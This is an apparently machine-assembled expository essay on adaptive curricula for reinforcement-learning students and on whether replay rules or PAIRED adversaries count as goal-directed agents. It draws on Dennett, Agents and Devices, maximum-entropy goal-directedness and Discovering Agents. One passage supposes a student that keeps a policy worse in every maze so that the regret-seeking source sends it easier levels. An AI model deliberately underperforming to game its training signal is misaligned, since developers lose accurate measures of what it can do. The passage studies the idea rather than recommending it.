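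A student that knows the actual proportions can maximise its expected return. Heading straight is best until corridor mazes make up 56% of the mazes, the mixed policy is best from 56% to 64%, and following the wall is best above 64%.

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) studied decision rules through the axioms they satisfy. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* explains that in game theory, nature has probabilities but no preferences, unlike a player. A student that maximises its worst return therefore treats nature as if it were a hostile player.

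Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, set out versions of Milnor's axioms, and two of them show weaknesses in the rules. One axiom requires that splitting a state of the world into two identical copies change nothing. Averaging with equal weights violates it. If the developer lists left-turning and right-turning corridor mazes separately, heading straight drops from first place to last, with an average of 0.33, and following the wall comes first, with 0.4. The other two columns stay the same. So under domain randomization, the best policy can depend on how the developer happens to list the parameters.

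The other axiom requires that adding an option not change the ranking of the existing ones. Minimax regret satisfies only a weaker version, which covers new options that are not the sole best choice in any state. Suppose we add a fourth policy that earns 0.9 in corridor mazes and nothing in open ones. None of the three rules selects it, but it raises the best available score in corridor mazes to 0.9. The mixed policy's greatest regret becomes 0.7, so minimax regret now selects following the wall, whose greatest regret is 0.6.

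The worst-case rule has a different weakness. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, it prefers a policy that scores 0 on both levels to one that scores 100 on one level and −1 on the other. Adding an impossible maze to the table, where every policy earns 0, makes all three worst returns equal, so the rule can no longer rank the policies. The maze does not change the regret rule's choice. Puppe and Schlag also show that if every payoff in some states is lower than every payoff in the others, a rule that ignores those low-payoff states satisfies Milnor's axioms just as well as the worst-case rule does.

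### Why the response is what counts

Each of these rules can also be read as an assumption about how the source responds. Dennis and colleagues define the value of a policy $\pi$ as its expected return on the levels that the source sends to a student with that policy:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda(\pi)}\big[U^{\theta}(\pi)\big]$$

Here $\Lambda(\pi)$ is the source's distribution over levels and $U^\theta(\pi)$ is the return on level $\theta$. If the source sends both kinds of maze equally often, the three policies in the table earn 0.5, 0.4 and 0.475. If it always sends the maze where the student does worst, they earn 0, 0.4 and 0.2. If it always sends the maze of highest regret, they earn 0, 0.4 and 0.75. In each case, the corresponding decision rule selects the policy with the highest return.

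Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this for finite environments. Any ranking of policies is the same as ranking by expected return under some response $\Lambda$, provided only that it meets a condition on ties and never prefers a policy whose best result is below another policy's worst.

The formula depends on the source only through $\Lambda$. If two sources have the same response, every policy has the same value with both, so the same policies are best. This is true even if one source is a lookup table and the other is a network that learned its behaviour from rewards. It is also true for a whole curriculum, provided the response covers everything the source would do after any history the student could produce.

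A student that anticipates the source's response can also exploit it, even if that means learning less. Suppose the student could improve on the mixed policy in both kinds of maze, earning 0.3 in corridor mazes and 0.95 in open ones. Its regret would then be highest in corridor mazes, so the regret-seeking source would send those, and the student's return would fall from 0.75 to 0.3. A student that maximized only its return would therefore keep the mixed policy, even though it is worse in both kinds of maze.

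For this reason, a source that always sends the highest-regret level does not in general reproduce the minimax regret rule. Dennis and colleagues construct a more complicated response for that rule. It starts from levels on which all serious candidates earn the same, then shifts probability towards or away from each policy's highest-regret level until the expected returns rank the policies by their worst regret. Ordinary training avoids the problem in another way, because the student takes each level as given, and raising the return on a fixed level is the same as lowering the regret.

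### A friend, a foe and a random room

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test in which the best strategy depends only on how the source responds to the learner. An agent enters a room and chooses between two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. In the green room a friend places the reward, in the red room a foe does, and in the white room the placement is random.

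The friend and the foe are both fixed rules that predict the agent's next choice from a running average of its past choices. The friend puts the reward in the box the agent is most likely to choose, and the foe puts it in the one the agent is least likely to choose. Once the predictions have settled, an agent that picks the left box 90% of the time finds the reward about 90% of the time with the friend and 10% with the foe. An agent that picks each box half the time finds it half the time with either.

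The agent's best strategy is to stick to one box with the friend and choose at random with the foe. In the white room, it only has to learn which box contains the reward more often.

Leike and colleagues tested two algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, training a separate agent for each room. A2C learned a partly random policy and came close to the best possible result in all three rooms. Rainbow did well in the friend's room and the random room on most runs.

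With the foe, Rainbow's agents learned to walk into a wall until one of the algorithm's random exploratory moves took them left or right. This worked while random moves were common, but the results got worse as the training schedule gradually reduced them to 1% of moves. The published results leave out the worst five of 20 runs, so they make both algorithms look somewhat more reliable than they were.

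Each agent trained in only one room, so none had to identify which room it was in. A2C learned a suitable strategy for a foe from rewards alone. That foe was a formula with no training or reward of its own.

### When the student is unsure

Knowing how the source responds is more valuable when the student might face several different responses. For the three policies, suppose the student assigns some probability to a source that always sends the student's worst maze, and the rest to a source that sends an even mix. Heading straight is best if the first probability is below 11%, the mixed policy is best between 11% and 27%, and following the wall is best above 27%.

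At a 20% chance, the mixed policy earns 0.42 on average. A student that knew which source it faced would average 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, or 0.06 more per maze. If finding out required one deliberate failure that lost the student 0.9, as in the earlier corridor example, it would need 15 more mazes to make up the loss, and one failure would rarely be enough to identify the source.

These sums depend on whether the source is hostile, not on the mechanism that makes it hostile. The mechanism matters when the student needs to predict a response it has never observed. Two sources that have sent the same levels so far can send different ones after the student learns a new skill, the developers enlarge the mazes, or a different student takes over.

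A student that knows the formula for prioritized level replay can work out that the rule will score the new student's errors just as it scored the old one's, although the stored scores will reflect the old student until replays overwrite them. A trained adversary is harder to predict. Its reward suggests that it will eventually build mazes with high regret for the new student, but some adversaries collapsed in the experiments of Mediratta and colleagues, so that prediction can be unreliable. An adversary with frozen weights would not respond to the new student at all.

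### Caution that comes from the source

A student can also adapt to a responsive source without representing it at all. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* shows this by changing how a training program produces an agent's experience. The agents choose between two urns, each with ten marbles. A green marble earns 1, a red one loses 1, and a white one earns nothing. After the agent chooses, the program draws several marbles and uses the agent's own value estimates $\hat V$ to decide which one counts:

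$$\rho(o \mid a) \propto T(o \mid a)\,e^{\beta \hat V(o)}$$

$T(o \mid a)$ is the fair probability of outcome $o$ after choice $a$. A positive $\beta$ favours outcomes the agent values, and a negative $\beta$ favours outcomes it does not. This formula is close to the one Ortega and Legg use for friendly and hostile environments, except that this one tilts outcomes after the agent has chosen.

Suppose an urn holds five green and five red marbles, and an agent values each marble at its reward. With fair draws, the average is 0. With $\beta = -1$, the chance of green falls from 50% to about 12%, and the average falls to −0.76. An agent trained under these conditions does better to prefer an urn of white marbles. To a first approximation, it learns to value a choice at its average payoff plus $\beta$ times the variance, so the tilt matters more when payoffs vary more.

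The researchers tested five agents for each setting on all 66 possible contents of the risky urn, with white marbles as the alternative. With $\beta = -1$, the agents mostly took the white marbles. As $\beta$ rose, they chose the risky urn more often. At $\beta = 0$, they were nearly neutral. The pattern was similar when the agents could not see the urns' contents and had to learn about them over 20 draws.

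The paper suggests that an agent could become risk-seeking if another agent anticipated its plans and helped them succeed. In the experiment, a formula in place of the helper was enough to produce this effect. The habit can also persist after the source changes, so an agent that learned caution from a hostile source will turn down good risks if it later meets a neutral one.

A second experiment concerned ambiguity, where the agent does not know the probabilities or payoffs. The researchers trained 20 agents on red, green and white marbles, then trained another agent that received only the average and the spread of the 20 agents' value estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which were absent from the 20 agents' training and for which their estimates tended to differ. Blue marbles brought a reward in one version and a loss in the other.

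The test used yellow marbles, which were new to every agent. The more yellow marbles an urn held, the more the 20 agents disagreed. The final agent tended to avoid yellow marbles when blue ones had led to losses, and to seek them out when blue ones had led to rewards.

The same approach could help a student that meets an unfamiliar task source. Earlier, a student that knew only replay and PAIRED became nearly certain of the wrong source when its levels came from ACCEL. Separately trained students might disagree about what ACCEL will send next, which would suggest that none of them can predict this reliably. Whether the student should then be cautious depends on how unfamiliar sources have behaved in the past. The urn experiments also do not test whether the method works on whole curricula.

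### The cost of assuming a teacher

Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and other psychologists have found that people infer more from examples when they believe a teacher chose them than when the examples came up at random. This makes sense if there is a teacher, since a helpful one would not pick misleading examples. A student that wrongly assumes a teacher chose its levels will read too much into them. For instance, it might assume every maze has a reachable goal and search for too long in one where a random generator had walled the goal off.

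Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this mistake in robots that infer what people want from their actions. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who only wants to arrive takes the grass or the pavement equally often, but a person who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass.

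Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. Its estimate that grass is allowed falls to one in three if it assumes the person simply wants to arrive, and to zero if it assumes the person is teaching. In the second case, the robot becomes certain that grass is not allowed, which may well be false.

Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly assuming a teacher is never better than overlooking one, in any game where the human and the robot share the same payoff. They call a human who simply pursues the goal literal, and a robot that assumes such a human is a literal robot. From the highest payoff to the lowest, with ties possible, the pairings are:

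1. a human who teaches and a robot that expects teaching
2. a human who teaches and a literal robot
3. a literal human and a literal robot
4. a literal human and a robot that expects teaching

The proof needs only two facts. With either kind of human, the robot does at least as well when its assumption about that human is correct as when it is wrong, and teaching never makes the result worse for a literal robot.

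It is doubtful that a task source's efforts help a literal student in this way. A PAIRED adversary is rewarded for the student's regret rather than the student's return, so training the adversary need not make a literal student better off. The theorem supports caution about assuming a helpful teacher, but it does not rank the two mistakes when the source's payoff differs from the student's.

Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on recorded behaviour from 60 people, who walked through grids of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted points, so the robot had to choose among eight possibilities. One condition encouraged teaching by telling participants that another person would learn from their route and that they would earn a bonus for that person's points. In the other condition, participants earned points only for their own route.

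As the theorem predicts, assuming teaching when people were acting literally led to significantly worse guesses than the opposite mistake. Surprisingly, the robot that assumed teaching also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of these people. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's nearly unchanged accuracy. The mixture therefore explains only part of the result.

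Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help either. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring its hidden cause. Their example can be restated with two task sources and three kinds of level. One model gives the observed levels four times the probability that the other does. But when the models infer which source sent each level, the worse predictor gives the correct answers a probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the better predictor. (The paper's printed formula for the worse predictor has an exponent that is too high by one, which would reverse the result.) The worse predictor overstates how often one source sends an ambiguous kind of level, and this error happens to shift its guesses toward the correct source. A student could also get better at predicting its next maze while getting worse at identifying the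 source.

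## Does treating either source as an agent help to predict it?

A student that expects high-regret levels can often predict which levels come next without knowing whether a formula or a network is choosing them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that whether a system has beliefs and desires depends on how well such predictions work. His test doesn't require knowing how the source works internally, and the published record of what replay rules and PAIRED adversaries did is enough to start applying it.

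### Three ways to predict a machine

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways an opponent can predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the opponent works it out from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, the opponent assumes that the machine works as designed and works through the program's instructions to find the move. From the intentional stance, the opponent also assumes that the design is good, and predicts the move that would be most rational given the goal of winning and the information the computer has.

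The physical stance always works in principle, but for a computer it would take an absurd amount of labour. Design-stance predictions fail when a part breaks. Intentional-stance predictions also fail when the program has a weakness, because they assume that it plays well. Dennett expects the intentional stance to be useful when there is reason to think the design is close to optimal and the other two stances are impractical. He thought the best chess computers of 1971 already met those conditions.

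Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, applies the idea to a thermostat and a lectern. The thermostat turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room has reached the temperature it "wants". This description predicts the thermostat correctly, but an engineer who understands the switch doesn't need it. One could also say that the lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that beforehand, so the desire adds nothing.

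Dennett draws no sharp line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that people merely find it handy to describe that way, but he says the description becomes firmer as a system's inner states fit fewer jobs. A simple thermostat's inner state could just as well control the water level in a tank. If engineers gave the thermostat eyes, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuel suppliers, it would have many ways to learn about the cold and deal with it, and its inner states would fit hardly any job except heating a particular room.

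### "It wants levels you nearly solve"

Anyone with the rule-driven curriculum's code and stored scores can calculate the exact probability of every replay in a few lines, so attributing a desire to the curriculum can't improve the prediction.

An observer who knows only the student's success rates, however, can use the description "it wants levels you nearly solve" to form expectations. They would expect few mastered levels and few hopeless ones, and they would expect a level to appear less often once the student masters it. The original rule behaves roughly this way when the student predicts its returns well.

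Predictions based on the supposed desire fail wherever the formula departs from it. In the maze experiments of Jiang and colleagues, three in ten replay draws depended on how long a level had waited, regardless of its score. One surprising failure on a mastered maze can also bring that maze straight back. In the robot simulation of Rutherford and colleagues, the student had already mastered most of the levels in the replay buffer. An observer relying on the supposed desire would have predicted otherwise, but the formula and the student's poor value predictions explain this.

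The observer could also drop the word "wants" and say that levels solved about half the time tend to recur. Attributing a desire to the replay rule would help only if it let the observer predict new ways of reaching the same end. A person who wanted nearly solvable levels and ran out of them might edit an old level or ask for different ones. The rule can only draw from its list, so the intentional stance would lead the observer to expect behavior the rule can't produce.

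*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that a goal explanation should cover a range of behaviour that no single mechanism covers exactly. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations. The goal of getting food explains all of this behaviour, but no single chemical explanation covers exactly the same range. Replay does not meet this condition, because one short mechanism explains everything it does.

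### "It wants regret"

A PAIRED adversary has far more ways to reach its supposed goal, because a huge number of layouts could defeat the protagonist while letting the antagonist through. Its weights are also useless to a human reader. A developer can sample a thousand mazes from the network to see what it builds now, but would have to run the training to find out what it will build after another thousand updates.

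"The adversary wants regret" is an easy guess to make about those later mazes. In the experiments of Dennis and colleagues, it correctly predicted that the adversary would avoid impossible mazes, that the paths would get longer as the protagonist improved, and that a regret-seeking opponent would leave the hopper able to move where a minimax opponent would not.

The same guess did badly on the adversaries that Mediratta and colleagues studied. An adversary that wanted regret and could place 60 pieces of wall should not have drifted towards sparse mazes on which both students did equally well. The design stance does better here. Someone who knows that such networks train with one late reward and nothing to keep their choices varied would expect some of them to get stuck. That reasoning also suggests an entropy bonus, the remedy that worked. The guess failed in the way Dennett warns of, because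 it assumed good design where there was a design weakness.

The prediction also depends on which desire the observer attributes to the adversary. In mazes with a locked door, true regret is high if neither student has learned to use the key. An adversary that wanted high true regret would build such mazes, but PAIRED's estimate gives no reward for them. "It wants a large gap between these two students" predicts the adversary better. That desire just restates the reward, so an observer has to know something about the design to attribute it.

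Dennett argues for keeping the goal description even when a better predictor exists. He imagines Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and voice. They would still miss something if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, two PAIRED adversaries with entirely different weights can both build short mazes that only the antagonist solves, and so can random edits scored by PAIRED's regret estimate. Someone who studied each mechanism separately could miss what they share. This supports describing all of them, including the untrained edit process, by what they select for.

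### Agents and devices

These comparisons have been informal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A "device" is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a goal plus the assumption that the system usually takes a best action for reaching it. Each hypothesis is a weighted mixture of many specific candidates, and both start with a probability of one half. If $M_d$ and $M_g$ are the probabilities that the device mixture and the agent mixture give to the observed behaviour, then

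$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The calculation allows for imperfect agents. Each agent takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$.

The test world was a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moved one square at a time. Under the device description, the triangle's next move depended only on its last move and what was in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about $10^{14}$ possible deterministic rules. Under the agent description, the triangle was heading for one of the four balloons. The experimenters chose the paths. The table gives the negative natural logarithm, in nats, of the probability that each mixture assigned to a path. Lower is better, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring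 mixture by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
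| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

On the direct path, the agent description leads by 6.85 nats, or about 940 to 1. It leads by even more on the clumsy path to the blue balloon, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reaction would seldom have got there. On the random moves, both descriptions do worse than giving each direction a probability of one quarter, which would score 138.6.

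Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the borderline between device and agent, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. They contrast it with the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go program. That network reacts directly to the board without searching ahead, so it is mechanically a device, but describing its mechanism would take an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

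Replay resembles the thermostat because its rule and any goal that fits it are both short. A PAIRED adversary that trains well resembles AlphaGo's network. Once an adversary has collapsed, however, "it builds sparse mazes" is as short as the goal and predicts its behavior better.

### Why the verdict depends on the observer

Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability, because it depends on what the observer knows and which hypotheses the observer considers. For example, on the path that changes balloons, the agent mixture scored 30.3 because it allowed for a change of goal. Without that allowance it scored 92.1, and the device description would have scored much better.

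The starting weights raise a deeper problem. A natural choice is to give each description a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, so that shorter descriptions start with more weight. But if the devices include every possible computer program, one of them plans how to reach goals. Any agent can then be rewritten as a device by adding a fixed number of bits, so the odds in favour of "agent" can't exceed a fixed limit, however much behaviour is observed. A prior that also penalises slow programs weakens this effect, but it gives the agent hypothesis the advantage, because that hypothesis isn't penalised for its planning. Almost everything may then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the goal to compensate, which is reasonable, but another observer could choose differently.

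For example, a small curriculum might have four levels with regrets of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. A replay rule sends them with probabilities 0.437, 0.226, 0.194 and 0.143. These figures come from the earlier replay table at a temperature of 1 and assume that its scores rank the levels by regret. A hypothetical collapsed adversary sends the same levels with probabilities 0.10, 0.85, 0.03 and 0.02. Over 20 draws, if nothing changes between draws, typical counts would be 9, 4, 4 and 3 for the rule and 2, 17, 1 and 0 for the adversary.

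Three observers apply the formulas from *Agents and Devices* to these counts. The first assumes that a device would draw each level at some fixed but unknown rate, and that an agent would want the level with the most regret. The second assumes the same about an agent but knows the exact probabilities from the code or the weights. The third, like the first, does not know the probabilities, and assumes that an agent might want any one of the four levels.

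| Observer | Replay rule | Collapsed adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Rates unknown, goal is regret | Agent, 5.5 to 1 | Device, 250,000 to 1 |
| Probabilities known, goal is regret | Device, 4 to 1 | Device, 29 million to 1 |
| Rates unknown, any level may be the goal | Agent, 2 to 1 | Agent, 2 to 1 |

The behaviour is the same in every row. An observer who reads the code stops classing the replay rule as an agent and classes it as a device, as the engineer does with the thermostat. An observer classes the adversary as an agent once they allow "send the second level" as a possible goal.

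Dennett rejects the more radical form of this relativity. He argues that it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. Each of the six verdicts in the table is such a fact, but because they are verdicts on different questions, none of them settles whether the source is an agent for everybody.

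### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, not a yes-or-no verdict. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal with some level of competence than by giving every option the same probability.

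To predict what a goal-seeker would do, they use the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. For a single choice among $n$ options with utilities $u_1,\ldots,u_n$, this gives option $i$ a probability proportional to $e^{b u_i}$. The number $b$ represents competence. At $b=0$ the choice is random, and as $b$ grows the best option takes all the probability. If the system actually chooses option $i$ with probability $p_i$, its score is

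$$\text{MEG} = \max_b \; \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{e^{b u_i}}{\sum_j e^{b u_j}} \; + \; \ln n$$

The sum is the average log-probability of the goal-based prediction, at the competence level that fits best. A uniform guess scores $-\ln n$, so adding $\ln n$ subtracts that score.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and it heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, and a 50/50 guess has −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

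MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utilities or adding a constant to them does not change the score. Random behaviour scores zero, as does any system measured against a goal it cannot affect. Only a system that always takes the uniquely best option, or always the uniquely worst, reaches the maximum. They deliberately count consistently choosing the worst option as goal-directed, because a mouse that reliably avoids cheese is not doing so by accident. They note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

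In the experiments, the system moved towards a goal on a 4 by 10 grid, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew it towards the cliff. Its goal-directedness score fell towards zero as its moves became more random. The score also fell when its behaviour stayed optimal but the goal widened from one square to four, because more ways of behaving then succeeded and success was weaker evidence that the system was aiming for the goal. Similarly, early in a curriculum, when a student fails nearly every solvable maze, almost any source will send high-regret mazes, so an observer learns little from seeing them.

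When the goal is unknown, the measure takes the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. This score stayed high in the grid with the wide goal because the system always went to the nearest goal squares, which fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those squares.

### Scoring the two sources

For the four levels, the utility of sending a level is its regret. Sending them at random gives an average regret of 0.25, while the replay rule averages 0.349. The regret-seeking prediction fits the rule best at $b \approx 1.79$, where its probabilities of 0.43, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.15 are close to the rule's own. The score is still only 0.09 nats out of a possible 1.39, because the rule spreads its choices almost as evenly as a random source.

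The collapsed adversary averages 0.318, and its best fit is at $b \approx 1.23$. That fit gives the second level a probability of 0.26, but the adversary sends it 85% of the time. The adversary's score is 0.04. By this measure, the fixed formula is more goal-directed towards regret than the network trained to maximise regret.

The next table adds two sources: the same replay rule at the temperature of 0.1 that Jiang and colleagues used, and an adversary that chooses the level with the most regret as consistently as the collapsed adversary chooses its level. Unlike the earlier columns, the second-to-last column allows any preference over the levels, and the last treats the choice as one between two groups, the levels with regret of at least 0.3 and the rest.

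| Source | Probabilities | Towards regret (max. 1.39) | Any preference over levels (max. 1.39) | Two groups (max. 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.25 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replay, temperature 1 | 0.437, 0.226, 0.194, 0.143 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Replay, temperature 0.1 | 0.904, 0.011, 0.050, 0.035 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Collapsed adversary | 0.10, 0.85, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
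| Successful adversary | 0.85, 0.10, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.49 |

Changing one constant in the replay formula multiplies its score by about ten, but few people would say that the formula had acquired a goal. At its sharp setting, the formula also slightly outscores the successful adversary. A high score means that the goal predicts the choices well, and a formula can be as predictable in this way as a trained network.

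### Which goal, and which choices?

Whether the replay rule or the collapsed adversary scores higher depends on the proposed goal. With regret as the goal, the gentler replay rule scores about twice as high as the adversary. If any preference over levels counts as a goal, the adversary scores 0.83 and the replay rule 0.09.

MacDermott and colleagues advise measuring goals over the consequences of a system's actions. If a utility function can reward the actions themselves, every deterministic system gets the maximum score for goal-directedness, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. Their advice excludes any preference over which levels to send, since sending levels is all that a task source does.

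The advice does not fix the problem in the example, because a preference can be about regret without favouring more of it. The four levels all have different regrets, so a utility function that peaks at a regret of 0.3 picks out the second level exactly, and the collapsed adversary again scores 0.83. A theorem in the same paper shows why the problem is general. If a decision affects a target only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for some preference about that variable as for any preference about the target. A task source affects regret only through the levels it sends, so if preferences over levels are unrestricted, some preference over levels always predicts at least as well as any preference about regret.

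A change in the student can separate these goals. If the student masters the second level, that level's regret falls to zero. A source whose goal was regret near 0.3 should then stop sending that level, but a collapsed adversary may keep sending it as often as before. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes could distinguish true goals from ones that merely happened to fit, but leave this for later work. Their own score would not directly show the difference. If the adversary's probabilities stayed the same, its score towards regret would rise from 0.04 to 0.13, because its choices would now favour low regret more reliably than they had favoured high regret.

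The score also depends on how the choices are described. In the last column of the table, which sorts the levels into two groups by regret, the collapsed adversary sends a level from the higher-regret group 95% of the time and scores 0.49, against 0.05 for the gentler replay rule. Both this two-way description and the four-way one are accurate, but only the four-way one records that the adversary neglects the best level. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and recommend reading a score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. A low score may only mean that the right variables were not measured.

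Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such problems are too fundamental to fix. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and point out that each goal can be refined indefinitely. They also object that the standard models contain only one agent. When two mice watch each other, what each should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. PAIRED has the same difficulty, because the regrets are fixed numbers in the example but in real training depend on two students who are learning from the adversary's levels.

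Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score describes only how well a model fits a system. Dennett could accept the second claim but deny the first, since how well a model fits is an objective matter. The dispute is over whether the score measures any fact beyond that fit. Rajcic and Søgaard would instead study goal-directed behaviour in simulations, looking at features such as persistence without first deciding what the goal is.

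*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) claims more broadly that whether something counts as an agent depends on prior choices, including where to draw the system's boundary and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. The choice of boundary matters for PAIRED. The adversary's network alone does not react to the student, so "it wants regret" stops predicting the network's behavior as soon as the student improves. The network together with its training procedure does react. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective, when it should be a feature of the system.

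Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a machine's internal dynamics are consistent with its holding beliefs about hidden facts, updating them properly and acting optimally on them. This test does not compare predictions, so it does not depend on rival hypotheses, but the observer must still propose the problem that the machine is supposedly solving. If that problem is maximizing regret, a collapsed adversary would also fail the test, because it does not act optimally.

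### Separating aim from ability

All the scores so far treat a source that aims at regret and misses in the same way as one that does not aim. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to tell these apart by asking how much of its ability a system uses. If $R$ is the system's average result, $R_0$ the result of random choices and $R_c$ the best result possible with the system's capabilities, then

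$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

In March and April 2025 they tested eight language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on building towers from up to five blocks. To find $R_c$, they measured each skill separately, such as estimating a block's height from noisy readings, and simulated how well a model would do if it used those skills fully. Most models fell short of this level on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from ordinary performance, which is some evidence that the measure reflects something besides skill.

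On the four levels, measured against a perfect choice, the replay rule at temperature 1 scores 0.28 and the collapsed adversary scores 0.19. If the best average the adversary could achieve were 0.33 instead of 0.6, it would score 0.85, and the natural conclusion would be that it was trying hard but lacked ability.

It is hard to say what a collapsed adversary can do. The results with the entropy bonus suggest that such networks can learn to do better, but one that has already collapsed may no longer have that ability in any useful sense. Everitt and colleagues could test their models on subtasks by asking the models to do them, but a maze-building network doesn't take instructions, so there is no obvious way to test its skills separately from how it uses them.

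Varying the situation can also reveal a tendency that we would miss by assuming a single goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in grid mazes that it could see in full. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, as expected if it was heading for the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

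In mazes with a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of attempts, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key. Assuming that the model wants to reach the goal predicts most of this behaviour, but an observer who never removed the door would not have discovered that the model also moves towards useless keys.

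Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to decide such cases. Consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability, and a system with a different goal may behave as expected while that serves its purpose. They therefore also trained probes on the model's internal activations, and recovered a rough map of the maze and plans several moves long.

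## Does the way either source is built make it an agent?

Behaviour can fit a goal by accident. A rock of the right size can block a pipe as well as an engineer's plug, but nobody thinks the rock is trying to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue for defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock does not meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers reacted differently to prices.

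They object that the calculation in *Agents and Devices* is based only on what a system actually does, so it may class the rock as an agent. They also object that very simple settings provide little behaviour to analyse. If a system makes a single choice between two options, the plain description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal cannot shorten it.

### Finding agents by experiment

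The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It can choose to go left or right, but the ground is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30.

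The test uses three variables: the mouse's choice, its position afterwards, and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, which is the rule that determines it. These are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. The experimenter then takes four steps:

1. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and give the system enough rounds to learn about the change.
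2. Note which mechanisms respond. If the mouse now slips three times in four, going left becomes the better choice and the mouse's policy switches. It also switches if the cheese is usually on the left.
3. Cut the choice off from its effects. If the mouse ends up on a random square whatever it chooses, its policy stops responding to the place of the cheese. The mouse was therefore responding because of what its choice could bring about, which makes the choice a decision.
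4. Cut each possible goal off from whatever follows it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the policy stops responding to the ice, so position was only a means. Nothing in the model follows from getting the cheese, so that is the goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right agents and goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent chooses the best available policy after each change. When the assumptions fail, it can produce false positives.

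### The test applied to replay and PAIRED

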